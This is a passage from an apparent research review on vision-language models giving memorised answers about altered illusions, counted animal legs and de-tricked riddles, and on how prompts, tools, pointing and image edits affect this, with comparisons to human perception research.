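In the closest test of this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same models images with altered leg counts and images with altered animal colours (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters by 32.6 points for counts and 15.3 points for colours. Without the examples, the model must therefore have got at least 32.6% of the counts and 15.3% of the colours wrong. The error also occurs with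 colours, but counting was the hardest of the five tasks.

Other results suggest that the number of steps is not the whole explanation. The size task in Visual CounterFact requires a comparison, yet the models usually answered from the picture. But they may not have been comparing the objects. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked "Which is smaller?" instead of "Which is bigger?", agreement with the original results fell to 48 to 54 per cent, about chance level.

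Models also give the stored answer when a task requires hardly any steps. Alzahrani and colleagues found low accuracy when the altered picture showed only one of the parts to be counted, or none. GPT-4V denied that the edited Hermann grid contained grey points, although it only had to report whether they were there.

The direction an object faces is a single property, like its colour, but the worked examples improved accuracy more for unusual directions than for colours in Wang and colleagues' two largest Qwen models. The gains for directions were 21 and 39.8 points. Part of this gain could come from learning which answers are allowed. Wang and colleagues doubt this explanation because the 8-billion-parameter model became less accurate with the same examples.

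The strength of the stored answer may matter as well. Training data contains many objects in unusual colours, such as toys and cartoon animals, but very few dogs with five legs. A model that always gave the usual colour would therefore make more training errors than one that always gave the usual number of legs. Models did better on buildings than on insects in *CounterCount*, which fits this idea.

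A model may also have learned from the explanations printed beside the original illusions to discount a visible difference in any picture that resembles them. It would not have learned to discount a strawberry's colour from anything it has read about strawberries.

These ideas about training are plausible but untested. Visual CounterFact cannot show whether the image prevails because the model's expectation is weak or because the change is conspicuous, since the recolouring usually covers the whole object. A test would need small colour changes on objects whose colour almost never varies, and large changes to counts that often vary.

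## What makes a model answer from the image

An intervention that makes a model use the image should raise its accuracy on altered images without lowering it on the originals. If one score rises about as much as the other falls, the intervention may only have changed which answer the model tends to give. By this standard, several published improvements are smaller than they look.

### Telling the model to look

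Vo and colleagues tried two simple instructions in VLMBias. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 18.92 per cent. Asking them to double-check their first answer raised it to 19.75 per cent.

Repeating the questions did not help much either. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered every question five times, and at least one of the five answers was right for only 26.55 per cent of the questions. On average, about 93 per cent of a model's answers to a question were the same. The errors are therefore mostly stable, and a majority vote would not correct them.

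Sun and colleagues used a longer instruction on the size illusions in VI-Probe. It told the models to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, weigh the visual evidence for "equal" and then for "not equal", and choose between them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Originals, before and after | Altered, before and after | Sum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% → 14.05% | 1.98% → 65.95% | 100.3 → 80.0 |
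| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69% → 58.68% | 22.98% → 51.24% | 100.7 → 109.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.90% → 53.72% | 30.41% → 51.57% | 102.3 → 105.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.45% → 21.49% | 72.31% → 77.02% | 98.8 → 98.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57% → 38.02% | 17.36% → 30.66% | 28.9 → 68.7 |

GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on the altered images and lost 84.30 on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched it from recall to visual analysis. But visual analysis should also show that equal lines are equal. GPT-5 recognised this in 100 per cent of the controls, with or without the instruction, and stopped answering "same" only when the inducers were present.

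A simpler description is that GPT-5 now answered "different" for most pictures that resembled an illusion. Its sum fell to 80, well below the 100 a model can reach while ignoring the alteration, so these scores are no evidence that it became more sensitive to the change.

GPT-5 may have recognised the figure and taken the instruction as a hint that the usual answer was wrong. Or, once it stopped relying on recall, the inducers may have distorted its comparison, leading it to make the same mistake people make. GPT-5 was asked only whether the two shapes differed, not which was larger, so its answers do not distinguish between these explanations.

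Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a modest real improvement. Its sum of 109.9 means it must have responded to some of the alterations, although it lost 19 points on the originals.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both kinds of image. Sun and colleagues suggest that its memory of the illusions is too weak to interfere, so the instruction to weigh both answers could improve its visual reasoning. But its sum is still well below 100, and it contradicted itself very often without the instruction. The instruction may simply have made its replies more consistent.

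### Examples and hints

Examples of altered pictures could also help by showing a model that a familiar animal may have an unusual number of legs. Before each question about an animal, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini and GPT-4.1 two labelled pictures, one of an animal with four legs and one of an animal with five. They then added a statement that someone had verified the labels, and finally a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

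| Prompt | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Two "verified" examples | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| "Verified" examples and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

With the hint, o4-mini rarely gave the usual number, but nearly 79 per cent of its answers were other wrong numbers. Suppressing the usual number was therefore not enough to make it count correctly. Some of its replies included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly.

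GPT-4.1 did much better, but the example in the prompt may account for much of its 60.81 per cent score. Most of the animals in the test had five legs, like the altered animal in the prompt, so a model that always answered "five" would score about 75 per cent without counting. Testing GPT-4.1 with the same hint on ordinary animals would show whether it was counting.

Sun and colleagues instead added visual hints, drawing alignment marks or measuring grids over the size illusions. The hints raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models and lowered it on the altered images for 13. On average, accuracy rose 6.1 points on the originals and fell 5.4 on the altered images, so the main effect was that models answered "same" more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 4 points on the originals and lost nearly 18 on the altered images.

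Sun and colleagues think that the marks make the image more closely match the remembered figure. That is plausible, because books often add guide lines to an illusion to show that the two lines are equal. A model could associate the guide lines with that explanation without using them to compare the two lines.

### Reasoning for longer and using tools

Reasoning in text lets a model count step by step, but it does not guarantee that the model will examine the picture. All the models in VI-Probe wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and GPT-5 still failed on nearly every altered illusion.

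In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of reasoning tokens that o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 used. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent and then fell, while the share of answers based on prior knowledge kept falling. Vo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overthinking.

The length of reasoning was left to the models, however, so they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, such as a Go board with 18 lines, and failed because those pictures were hard. Fixing the length for each question in advance would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The cases without reasoning are easier to interpret. On 36.1 per cent of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens, as one would expect if it treated the answer as obvious.

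Tools had a small overall effect. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run Python code to crop or enlarge the picture. On the largest images, accuracy was 23.18 per cent without tools and 25.08 per cent with tools available. Some of the gap could come from other differences between ChatGPT and the plain version of the model.

The effect was small partly because o4-mini used its tools for only 29.66 per cent of the questions. When it used them, it was right 51.59 per cent of the time on average across the seven domains. Vo and colleagues conclude that the tools work well but that the model is too confident to use them. But here too the model chose when to use the tools, and it may have done so mainly when it had already detected something odd.

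Going by the percentages, o4-mini used tools for 72 of the 182 questions about animals' legs and got 6 of those 72 right. These were its only correct answers about animals. Zooming in may have been necessary for counting the extra leg, but it was rarely enough.

For the optical illusions, o4-mini used tools only 6.82 per cent of the time. It spent an average of 2.27 seconds on an illusion and 9.89 seconds on an animal. Yes-or-no questions may take less time, but the short times are also consistent with the model recognising the figure and answering at once.

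### Models trained to point

Some models learn during training to point at objects by giving their coordinates, which they can then use to count. Vo and colleagues tested three of these models, Moondream-2B and two sizes of Molmo, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The three averaged 36.02 per cent on VLMBias, about twice the average of the five general models. Moondream-2B, with only 2 billion parameters, counted the legs correctly for 74.36 per cent of the altered animals.

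Moondream's counting function returns a list of coordinates, and the researchers took the length of the list as the model's answer. The model therefore never has to produce the word "four", so it has one fewer chance to answer from memory. It can still miscount by pointing at only four of the five legs.

Pointing is optional for the Molmo models, and the wording of the prompt affects how often they do it. They pointed for 38.87 per cent of questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and 63.18 per cent of instructions such as "Count the legs of this animal." Their accuracy was 29.49 per cent with the first wording and 45.29 per cent with the second. For the five general models, the same change of wording raised accuracy by only 1.20 percentage points.

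This is better evidence than the results for o4-mini's tools, because the researchers, rather than the models, chose the wording. It suggests that pointing itself improves the count. When the Molmo models pointed, they counted 83 to 90 per cent of the altered animals correctly.

The benefit did not extend to illusions. The three pointing models averaged 53.37 per cent on the original and altered figures together, compared with 50.87 per cent for the general models. Pointing at two circles does not show which is larger, so a model trained to count still has to compare their sizes some other way. On the patterned grids, the pointing models did worse than the general ones, averaging 6.15 per cent against 22.44.

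### Editing the picture before the model sees it

In February 2026, the DataCV Workshop (2026) held a competition to improve models' answers without changing their weights. Teams could design prompts, supply examples or give a model tools. Task I consisted of yes-or-no questions about original and altered images of classic illusions. The official score averaged the accuracies on the two kinds of image, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent.

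Zha and colleagues reached 90.48 per cent accuracy on the 630 test images with Claude Opus 4.6. Their software identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question, such as "length" or "parallel", and edits the picture accordingly. The model receives the edited picture with a prompt that explains what to look for. The final answer is the majority vote of five responses from the model.

| Figure | What the software does | What the model has to judge |
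|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | keeps only the orange circles, mirrors the left half of the picture and lays it over the right half | whether a ring shows around the edge of the overlay |
| Poggendorff, in which a diagonal line passes behind a bar | fits a line to the visible red segment and extends it across the bar | whether the extension meets the other segment |
| Café wall | adds ten vertical red lines | whether the gap between a column and a red line changes from top to bottom |
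| Colour bands | puts strips from the two ends side by side on grey and strengthens their colours | whether the strips clearly differ |
| Müller-Lyer | leaves the picture as it is | whether the lines differ dramatically in length |

Three vision-language models, including Claude Opus, proposed many of these edits. Zha and colleagues then implemented the edits and adjusted them based on tests on the 90 validation images.

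The software does much of the comparison for the model. For the Ebbinghaus figure, it removes the inducers and aligns the circles, so the model no longer has to compare two separate shapes. Counting the orange pixels in each half would answer the question without any model. For the Poggendorff figure, the software calculates where the line should go, and the model only checks whether the line reaches that point. The high score is therefore evidence that a model can report a difference after the software has removed the illusion and made the difference conspicuous, but not that the model would examine an unedited picture.

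The prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure also favours one answer: "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic; otherwise answer EQUAL." This bias alone cannot produce a high official score. The pipeline scored 98.57 per cent on the originals and 82.38 per cent on the altered images, so its answers must have changed with most of the alterations. But the bias may help explain why nearly all the errors were on altered images.

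The largest gain in Zha and colleagues' method came from the new prompts and the voting, although they call the image editing its core. A simple version scored 56.67 per cent on the official test. Highlighting the relevant regions and adding reference lines raised the score to 73.10 per cent, and the new prompts and five votes added another 17.38 points. Voting added about 3.4 points in a separate trial, so the prompts probably account for most of the 17.38. But many of the prompts would make no sense without the edits, because they explain what a ring or a gap in the edited picture means.

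Their comparison with simpler methods is less reliable. On a sample of the test set, Opus 4.6 scored 62.75 per cent without help, 66.67 with four examples, 68.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 74.51 with general sharpening and contrast. Zha and colleagues give the sample size as 63, but these percentages match 32, 34, 35 and 38 correct answers out of 51. The scores differ by only a few images, which is too few to rank the methods.

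The full pipeline's 98.41 per cent does fit 63 images, so the comparison may mix two samples. The 62.75 per cent also looks like the share of correct answers, not an average of the accuracies on original and altered images. If so, it is not evidence that the unaided model responded to the alterations.

### Two rankings of the same competition

*Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different ranking for Task I from the one Zha and colleagues give. It lists the winner at 71.67 per cent and its own entry second at 69.05. Zha and colleagues also report finishing second, but with 90.48 per cent and a winner less than half a point ahead.

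Both rankings seem to come from the test phase, so a difference in phase would not explain why they disagree. All the accuracies on original and altered images in both papers correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which a validation set of 90 images could not produce.

Wang and Wang won Task I, and Guo and colleagues came second, which matches the top of the lower-scoring table. The 71.67 per cent is therefore probably Wang and Wang's score, although their paper does not report a score. Zha and colleagues were not among the three prize-winners.

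The rules may explain why, since Task I did not allow pipelines that calculate the answer by measurement, according to Wang and Wang. Zha and colleagues argue that their software only adds visual aids and leaves the final judgement to the model. The organisers may have disagreed, or Zha and colleagues may have reported a provisional ranking. The workshop did accept their paper for publication, as it appears in the proceedings (CVF, *The 5th DataCV Workshop and Challenge*, 2026).

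### Drawing a line and ignoring it

Wang and Wang's system let models from the Gemini Flash family edit the image themselves. A model could draw lines and shapes on the image, enlarge parts of it and place two parts side by side, in up to ten rounds. The prompt recommended a sequence of steps for each type of question but did not state the answer. Each step produced a new image, and the model could return to any earlier one.

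For a figure in which straight lines look bowed, the model was prompted to draw a straight line at the same height as the line in question and enlarge the area around both. The model nearly always put its line in the right place. In altered figures, the original line visibly curved away from the new one, yet the model often still answered that the original was straight.

This is an example of a model failing to use evidence it produced itself. Wang and Wang describe it from the system's logs and do not count how often it happened. The example also suggests why the pipeline by Zha and colleagues did better. Their software often removed the familiar inducers, while a line drawn on the original picture leaves them in view. Their prompts also explained what each visible result meant. But the two systems used different models, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences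 from the effect of the model.

Guo and colleagues used only a text prompt. It forbids the model to estimate lengths, angles or numbers, then tells it to separate the objects in question from the background and consider the opposite answer before deciding. The reason for the ban is that models estimate these quantities badly and then rely on the estimates.

Their entry scored 70.48 per cent on the originals and 67.62 per cent on the altered images, while the winner scored 81.43 and 61.90 per cent. The two scores sum to 138 for their entry and 143 for the winner, so both systems responded to many alterations. Guo and colleagues do not report how the same model performed without their prompt, so the prompt's contribution is unknown. They describe only one example in detail, a figure whose line segments really are aligned, and a model could get it right from recall alone.

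### Training on pairs of pictures

Training, unlike prompts and edits, changes the model. Sun and colleagues propose training models on pairs of original and altered pictures, with an objective that rewards them for changing their answer when the relevant fact changes. Wang and Wang also recommend adding altered illusions to the training data. Neither group tested its proposal.

Both members of each pair matter because a model trained only on altered illusions could learn to answer "different" whenever it recognises the figure, much as GPT-5 did when told to ignore prior knowledge. With pairs, resemblance to a famous illusion no longer predicts the answer, so the model can earn the full reward only by using the part of the picture that differs.

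Zhou and colleagues' training on VLMBias comes closest to this, but it may have taught the model the answers for particular images. Shahgir and colleagues' training on squiggles did carry over to new shapes. However, the model had no memorized answer to override, so the same method might work less well on the Ebbinghaus figure.

Such training could also make models worse at ordinary pictures. For example, they might leave hidden legs out of a count. A proper test would therefore include ordinary photographs with hidden parts, as well as original and altered versions of illusions not in the training set.

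## How the error differs from a human illusion

When a user asks about an altered Ebbinghaus figure in which the circles differ in size, a model will often reply that the left circle looks bigger but is really the same size as the right one. People correctly say this about the original figure, where they have a recalcitrant perception, an appearance that persists even though the viewer knows it is false. For the altered figure the reply is wrong, and the model reports a conflict between appearance and fact that a person looking at the picture would not experience.

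### An appearance that outlasts belief

In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) used conflicts between what people see and what they believe to argue that part of human vision works independently of beliefs. A person can measure the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure, find them equal, and still see one as longer. An Ames room is distorted so that someone on one side looks much bigger than someone on the other, even to a person who built the room. Pylyshyn contrasts this with ordinary stubbornness, because the viewer has changed their belief but still sees the illusion.

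Pylyshyn calls a mental process cognitively penetrable if new beliefs change its results in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because what people learn changes their answers. On his account, early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces in view, is not penetrable. He argues that beliefs can influence seeing only before this stage, by directing attention, and after it, when people draw on memory to recognise what is in front of them.

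*Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2015) defends a broader claim that also covers conscious visual experience. It counts more than 160 papers since 1995 reporting that desires, moods, beliefs and similar states change what people see. One reported that wearing a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper. Firestone and Scholl argue that none provides convincing evidence. Many psychologists disagree, but Pylyshyn notes that even Jerome Bruner, an early advocate of the opposite view, accepted that perception is less open to correction than reasoning.

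The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same argument in the 1980s, and Amir and Firestone (2025) quote it at length in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. Anyone interested in popular psychology knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. "Why isn't perception penetrated by THAT piece of background theory?" Fodor asked. In a vision-language model, the knowledge that the lines are equal does determine many of the answers, including answers about pictures in which the lines are unequal.

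Philosophers discuss a similar conflict in emotions. Someone may be afraid of flying while believing that the flight is safe. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call such an emotion recalcitrant. Sabine Döring compares it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, because in both cases the world seems different from how the person judges it to be. Michael Brady objects that we can criticise the fear as irrational but not the illusion.

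### What holds out against what

In the human case, an appearance holds out against a belief. In the model, something learned about the figure holds out against the picture.

The difference is clearest after measurement. A person who measures the original Müller-Lyer lines learns that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. The models in Wang and Wang's system often kept their answer even after drawing an accurate reference line that contradicted it.

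The two errors also differ in the past experience they require. A person can experience the Müller-Lyer illusion without having seen or heard of the figure before. Amir and Firestone report that the illusion also occurs in non-human animals and in people who were born blind and later gained their sight. They use this evidence against an older theory that people acquire the illusion by growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners. They argue that the illusion comes from innate and very old biases.

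A model can make its mistake about the altered figure in this way only if it has learned something about the original. Amir and Firestone reject a theory they call the Cultural Byproduct Hypothesis. That name would suit the models' error better than the human illusion, because the models' error depends on a culture in which people print these figures next to explanations of them.

### Human illusions may depend on priors too

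This contrast between the human and the model is too simple in one respect. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, followed the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in treating perception as unconscious inference. On this view, the visual system combines data from the eyes with past knowledge to form something like a scientific hypothesis about what is there.

One example is Gregory's explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Amir and Firestone describe, in which an assumption about corners makes two equal lines look unequal. The arrowheads resemble the corners of a building, one seen from outside and the other from inside. If the visual system takes one line to be farther away, it also takes that line to be longer, because a more distant edge has to be longer to appear the same length in the image.

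On this account, a prior also overrides the picture in people. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, give a mathematical version of the account for moving images. They assume that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. A system that makes the best estimate under these assumptions will misjudge some movements, and they found that this model accounts for a wide variety of the illusions people report.

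Priors may not explain every illusion. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Amir and Firestone list several competing theories, including one in which vision averages over all the parts of the figure and another in which it loses fine detail. They add that no complete explanation exists and that several causes may operate at once. The illusion also appears in versions without straight lines, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the corners of buildings.

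When a human illusion comes from a prior, the prior is a general assumption about scenes, such as "slow motion is more common", and it applies to any picture, whether or not the viewer has seen it before. The model's prior is a fact about one famous figure, "the central circles are equal", and it affects the model's answer only after the model has recognised the figure.

The priors also differ in what can correct them. Firestone and Scholl describe the assumptions behind human illusions as wired into the visual system, so learning the truth does not remove them. A model acquires its prior in training, and further training could change it. But Vo and colleagues found that just telling models to ignore what they knew and answer from the picture did little to help.

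### When a prior should lose

A prior is not a fault in itself. Suppose that 99 of every 100 pictures that look like the Ebbinghaus figure have equal circles. Before anyone compares the circles, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of "equal". Bayes' rule gives the odds after a measurement:

odds of "equal" after = odds before × P(measurement | equal) ÷ P(measurement | unequal)

If the measurement is ten times more probable with unequal circles than with equal ones, the odds fall to 99 to 10. "Equal" is still about 91 per cent likely, so a sensible observer would attribute the apparent difference to measurement error. If the measurement is 10,000 times more probable with unequal circles, the odds become 99 to 10,000, and "unequal" is about 99 per cent likely.

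Doubling the difference between the circles can turn the first case into the second. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a measured difference of d pixels is e^(d²/2σ²) times as likely if the circles really differ by d pixels as if they are the same size. Doubling d quadruples the exponent, which raises this ratio to its fourth power, so a ratio of 10 becomes 10,000.

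With a σ of about 9.3 pixels, a 20-pixel difference gives evidence of 10 to 1. The 40-pixel difference between circles of 140 and 100 pixels then gives 10,000 to 1:

| Measured difference | Evidence for "unequal" | Probability of "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 1.8 to 1 | 98% |
| 20 pixels | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 30 pixels | 178 to 1 | 36% |
| 40 pixels | 10,000 to 1 | 1% |

An observer who uses the prior soundly will therefore miss slight alterations and report large ones. Large real differences also override human illusions. Amir and Firestone describe a study, published in 1901, in which the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers asked people on Murray Island in the Torres Strait to slide one Müller-Lyer line until it seemed equal to the other. All of them left one line considerably shorter. The illusion is therefore equivalent to a certain difference in length, and a larger real difference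 outweighs it.

GPT-5's answers in VI-Probe do not follow this pattern, since its accuracy on altered illusions stayed at 5 per cent or less at every strength. An extreme prior is one possible explanation. To remain 95 per cent sure of "equal" when the evidence is 10,000 to 1 against it, an observer would need prior odds of 190,000 to 1. Altered versions may be that rare in the training data, but they are surely more common among pictures that people ask a model to judge, so a prior based on the training data would be wrong for the task.

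The other possibility is that the model gives the picture too little weight. In the small Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues patched, an alteration such as a fifth leg multiplied the odds of the true count by only about 1.35 in total. If the prior odds favoured the usual count by 99 to 1, evidence that weak would leave it almost 99 per cent likely. A fifth leg in plain view is much stronger evidence, so a model that underweights it can give the wrong answer even if its prior is reasonable.

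### Playing cards in the wrong colour

People also make errors when knowledge of a familiar thing overrides the picture. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students playing cards through a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a brief, fixed time. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had identified it correctly twice in a row.

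Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards, such as a red six of spades. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 per cent of the trick cards after a second. At some point, 27 of the 28 students reported a normal card in place of a trick one. For example, a student shown the red six of spades might confidently report a normal six of spades or a six of hearts.

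Some students held on to such an answer for a long time. One called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. In six cases, a student gave such an answer on more than 50 exposures and never identified the card. Bruner and Postman concluded that a little confirmation can make a wrong hypothesis persist, since a heart's shape is not very different from a spade's.

These mistakes resemble the models' errors more closely than the Müller-Lyer illusion does. The students knew what playing cards look like and reported a card that fitted this knowledge. But most of them corrected themselves when they saw the card for longer, and some were shocked at their earlier answers. Similarly, people in the experiment by Vo and colleagues rarely gave the usual number of legs after looking at an altered animal for two seconds. The models, by contrast, make their errors with no limit on viewing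 time.

Experience with trick cards helped as well:

| Cards the student had already seen | Average time needed for the trick card |
|---|---|
| None | 360 ms |
| One or more normal cards | 420 ms |
| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

Practice with the device cannot be the main reason the students improved, because practice with normal cards did not help. Bruner and Postman infer that the students had started to expect odd cards, although they admit that their design does not fully separate the effect of expectation from that of card order. Examples of altered pictures can help models too, but much less reliably.

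The averages in the table are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 114 milliseconds. Every student's first trick card belongs in one of the first two rows, and nobody saw more than four trick cards, so the overall average should be at least 190 milliseconds. The figures would be consistent if the 114 excludes cards that students failed to recognise within a second. In that case, the trick cards were even harder to recognise than the fourfold difference suggests.

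The explanation is less certain than the reported times. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later study, by Horner and Tung (2011), and records its outcome as mixed. It quotes them as calling their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

Psychologists also disagree about whether the students saw the wrong card or saw the right one and misidentified it. Pylyshyn cites the experiment as typical of work that persuaded many people that expectations change vision. He argues that such effects arise when people direct their attention or identify what they have seen. If so, the students' errors came from the stage that uses memory, which makes them even more like a model's recall.

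Other answers are harder to explain as misidentification. Half the students described the red spades or clubs as an intermediate colour, such as purple, brown or "black in red light", but only 15 per cent did so for normal red cards painted the same red. Bruner and Postman compare this with an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, who cut a leaf and a donkey out of the same green felt and lit both with a hidden red light. People matched each colour by adjusting a wheel with a green sector. They used 60 degrees of green for the leaf and 39 for the donkey, as if knowing that leaves are green had made the leaf look greener.

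If that interpretation is right, human vision also uses facts about particular things, and it differs less from a model's use of its prior than Firestone and Scholl would accept. Even so, the leaf did not look fully green to Duncker's participants. Their knowledge shifted the color match but did not replace what they saw, whereas a model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog gives the stored answer with no adjustment for the image.

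### Riddles without the trick

The error also occurs in tasks without pictures. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there can be four people. Fascendini and colleagues took the idea partly from Ullman's work on illusions.

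The researchers put each question to nine models ten times. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three riddles and three altered versions on paper with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Versions without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

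On the altered versions, 90.8 per cent of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People's errors on the real riddles were more mixed, and 57.6 per cent came from taking the question too literally.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40 per cent of each and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version.

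This is strong evidence that recall contributes to the errors, because poor vision cannot explain them and the same memory that helps a model answer the original riddle makes it more likely to get the altered version wrong. But memory does not make the error unavoidable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered versions correctly. The two models must therefore differ in how they use what they have memorised.

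The models also responded to the changed words more than most models respond to an altered illusion. The nine models' average scores on the two versions add up to 135.6. For most models in VI-Probe, the sum was about 96, which a model could reach even if it ignored the alteration.

The comparison with people is less direct than it looks. People scored only 50.5 per cent on the real riddles, so many of them evidently did not know the answers. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded eight answers from people who had met the riddle before. Someone who knows a riddle by heart is more like the model and might well give the old answer to the new question, but the experiment does not show how often that happens.

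A few of the altered versions are also odd. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the expected answer is "a fly". The answer to another still depends on a pun about spelling the word "that". People may find such questions suspicious too, but they answered most of the altered versions correctly. All the models worked without extended reasoning, so they may score higher with it.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are behaving rationally, since nearly every question that sounds like a riddle does contain a trick. They reply that, whether or not this counts as rational, the models are not checking whether this particular question contains one. The Bayes example supports their reply, because the text states plainly that there were four fish, whereas a blurred measurement would give a reader reason to doubt the number.

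The models' error could be excused as an attempt to correct a supposed mistake in the prompt, but this is less plausible for an altered illusion than for an altered riddle. Someone who reads a famous riddle with one word changed may reasonably suspect a misquotation and answer the question the writer seems to have meant, whereas nobody draws one circle 40 per cent wider than the other by accident.

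### Do the models see an illusion?

Ullman writes in the paper's subtitle that vision-language models "see illusions where there are none". Ullman prefers not to argue about whether a model has subjective experience, and defends the word "illusion" because it comes from a word for mocking or deceiving. Separately, Ullman doubts that a model reproduces the failures of human perception.

The word "see" can mislead even when applied to people. As Firestone (2019) explains in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, recognising something involves memory as well as vision, because the mind has to match what is in view with something stored. A person who identifies the Ebbinghaus figure may recall that its central circles are equal without seeing that they are. The same distinction between recalling and seeing applies to a model, whether or not it has experiences.

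Firestone and Scholl also warn that verbal reports can mix what people see with what they judge. Earlier researchers had found that people rated a room as darker after thinking about unethical actions. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but had people choose from patches of grey instead of numbers. If everything had looked darker, the patches would have too, and the effect should have cancelled out. People still chose darker patches, so the effect could not have been a change in how the room looked.

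Tests of altered illusions also rely on verbal answers. If a model says that two circles of different sizes are "the same size", its error would closely resemble a visual illusion only if it represented the circles wrongly. It might instead have ignored an accurate representation or never compared the circles.

We can ask what a model represents without deciding whether it has experiences. Pylyshyn distinguishes two meanings of "I see a dog": that the thing in front of me is a dog, or that I see it as a dog, whatever it really is. For a model, a rough equivalent of the second is what its internal states represent. Probes of small open models suggest that these states often represent the fifth leg even when the model answers "four". If the same is true of altered illusions, which nobody has tested, the model represents the circles as unequal but reports them as equal. It would then be misleading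 to say that the model "sees an illusion", because the error would be in its answer rather than its representation. A closer human comparison is the person Ullman imagines, who glances at the altered checker shadow and says "I know this one".

The strongest evidence for a human-like illusion in models comes from original figures, where many answers about appearance did not change when the models were given the truth. Watanabe compares this with how human illusions persist, although learned descriptions of the figures could produce the same answers.

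Even if models perceive some illusions, this would not explain their answers about altered figures. When Shinozaki and colleagues asked separately about fact and appearance, the models usually described the appearance correctly and got the fact wrong. A person who has measured a figure that causes an illusion does the reverse: they know the fact but still see the figure incorrectly. "Reports an illusion" is therefore safer than "sees an illusion", because it describes what the model wrote without assuming how the model arrived at it.
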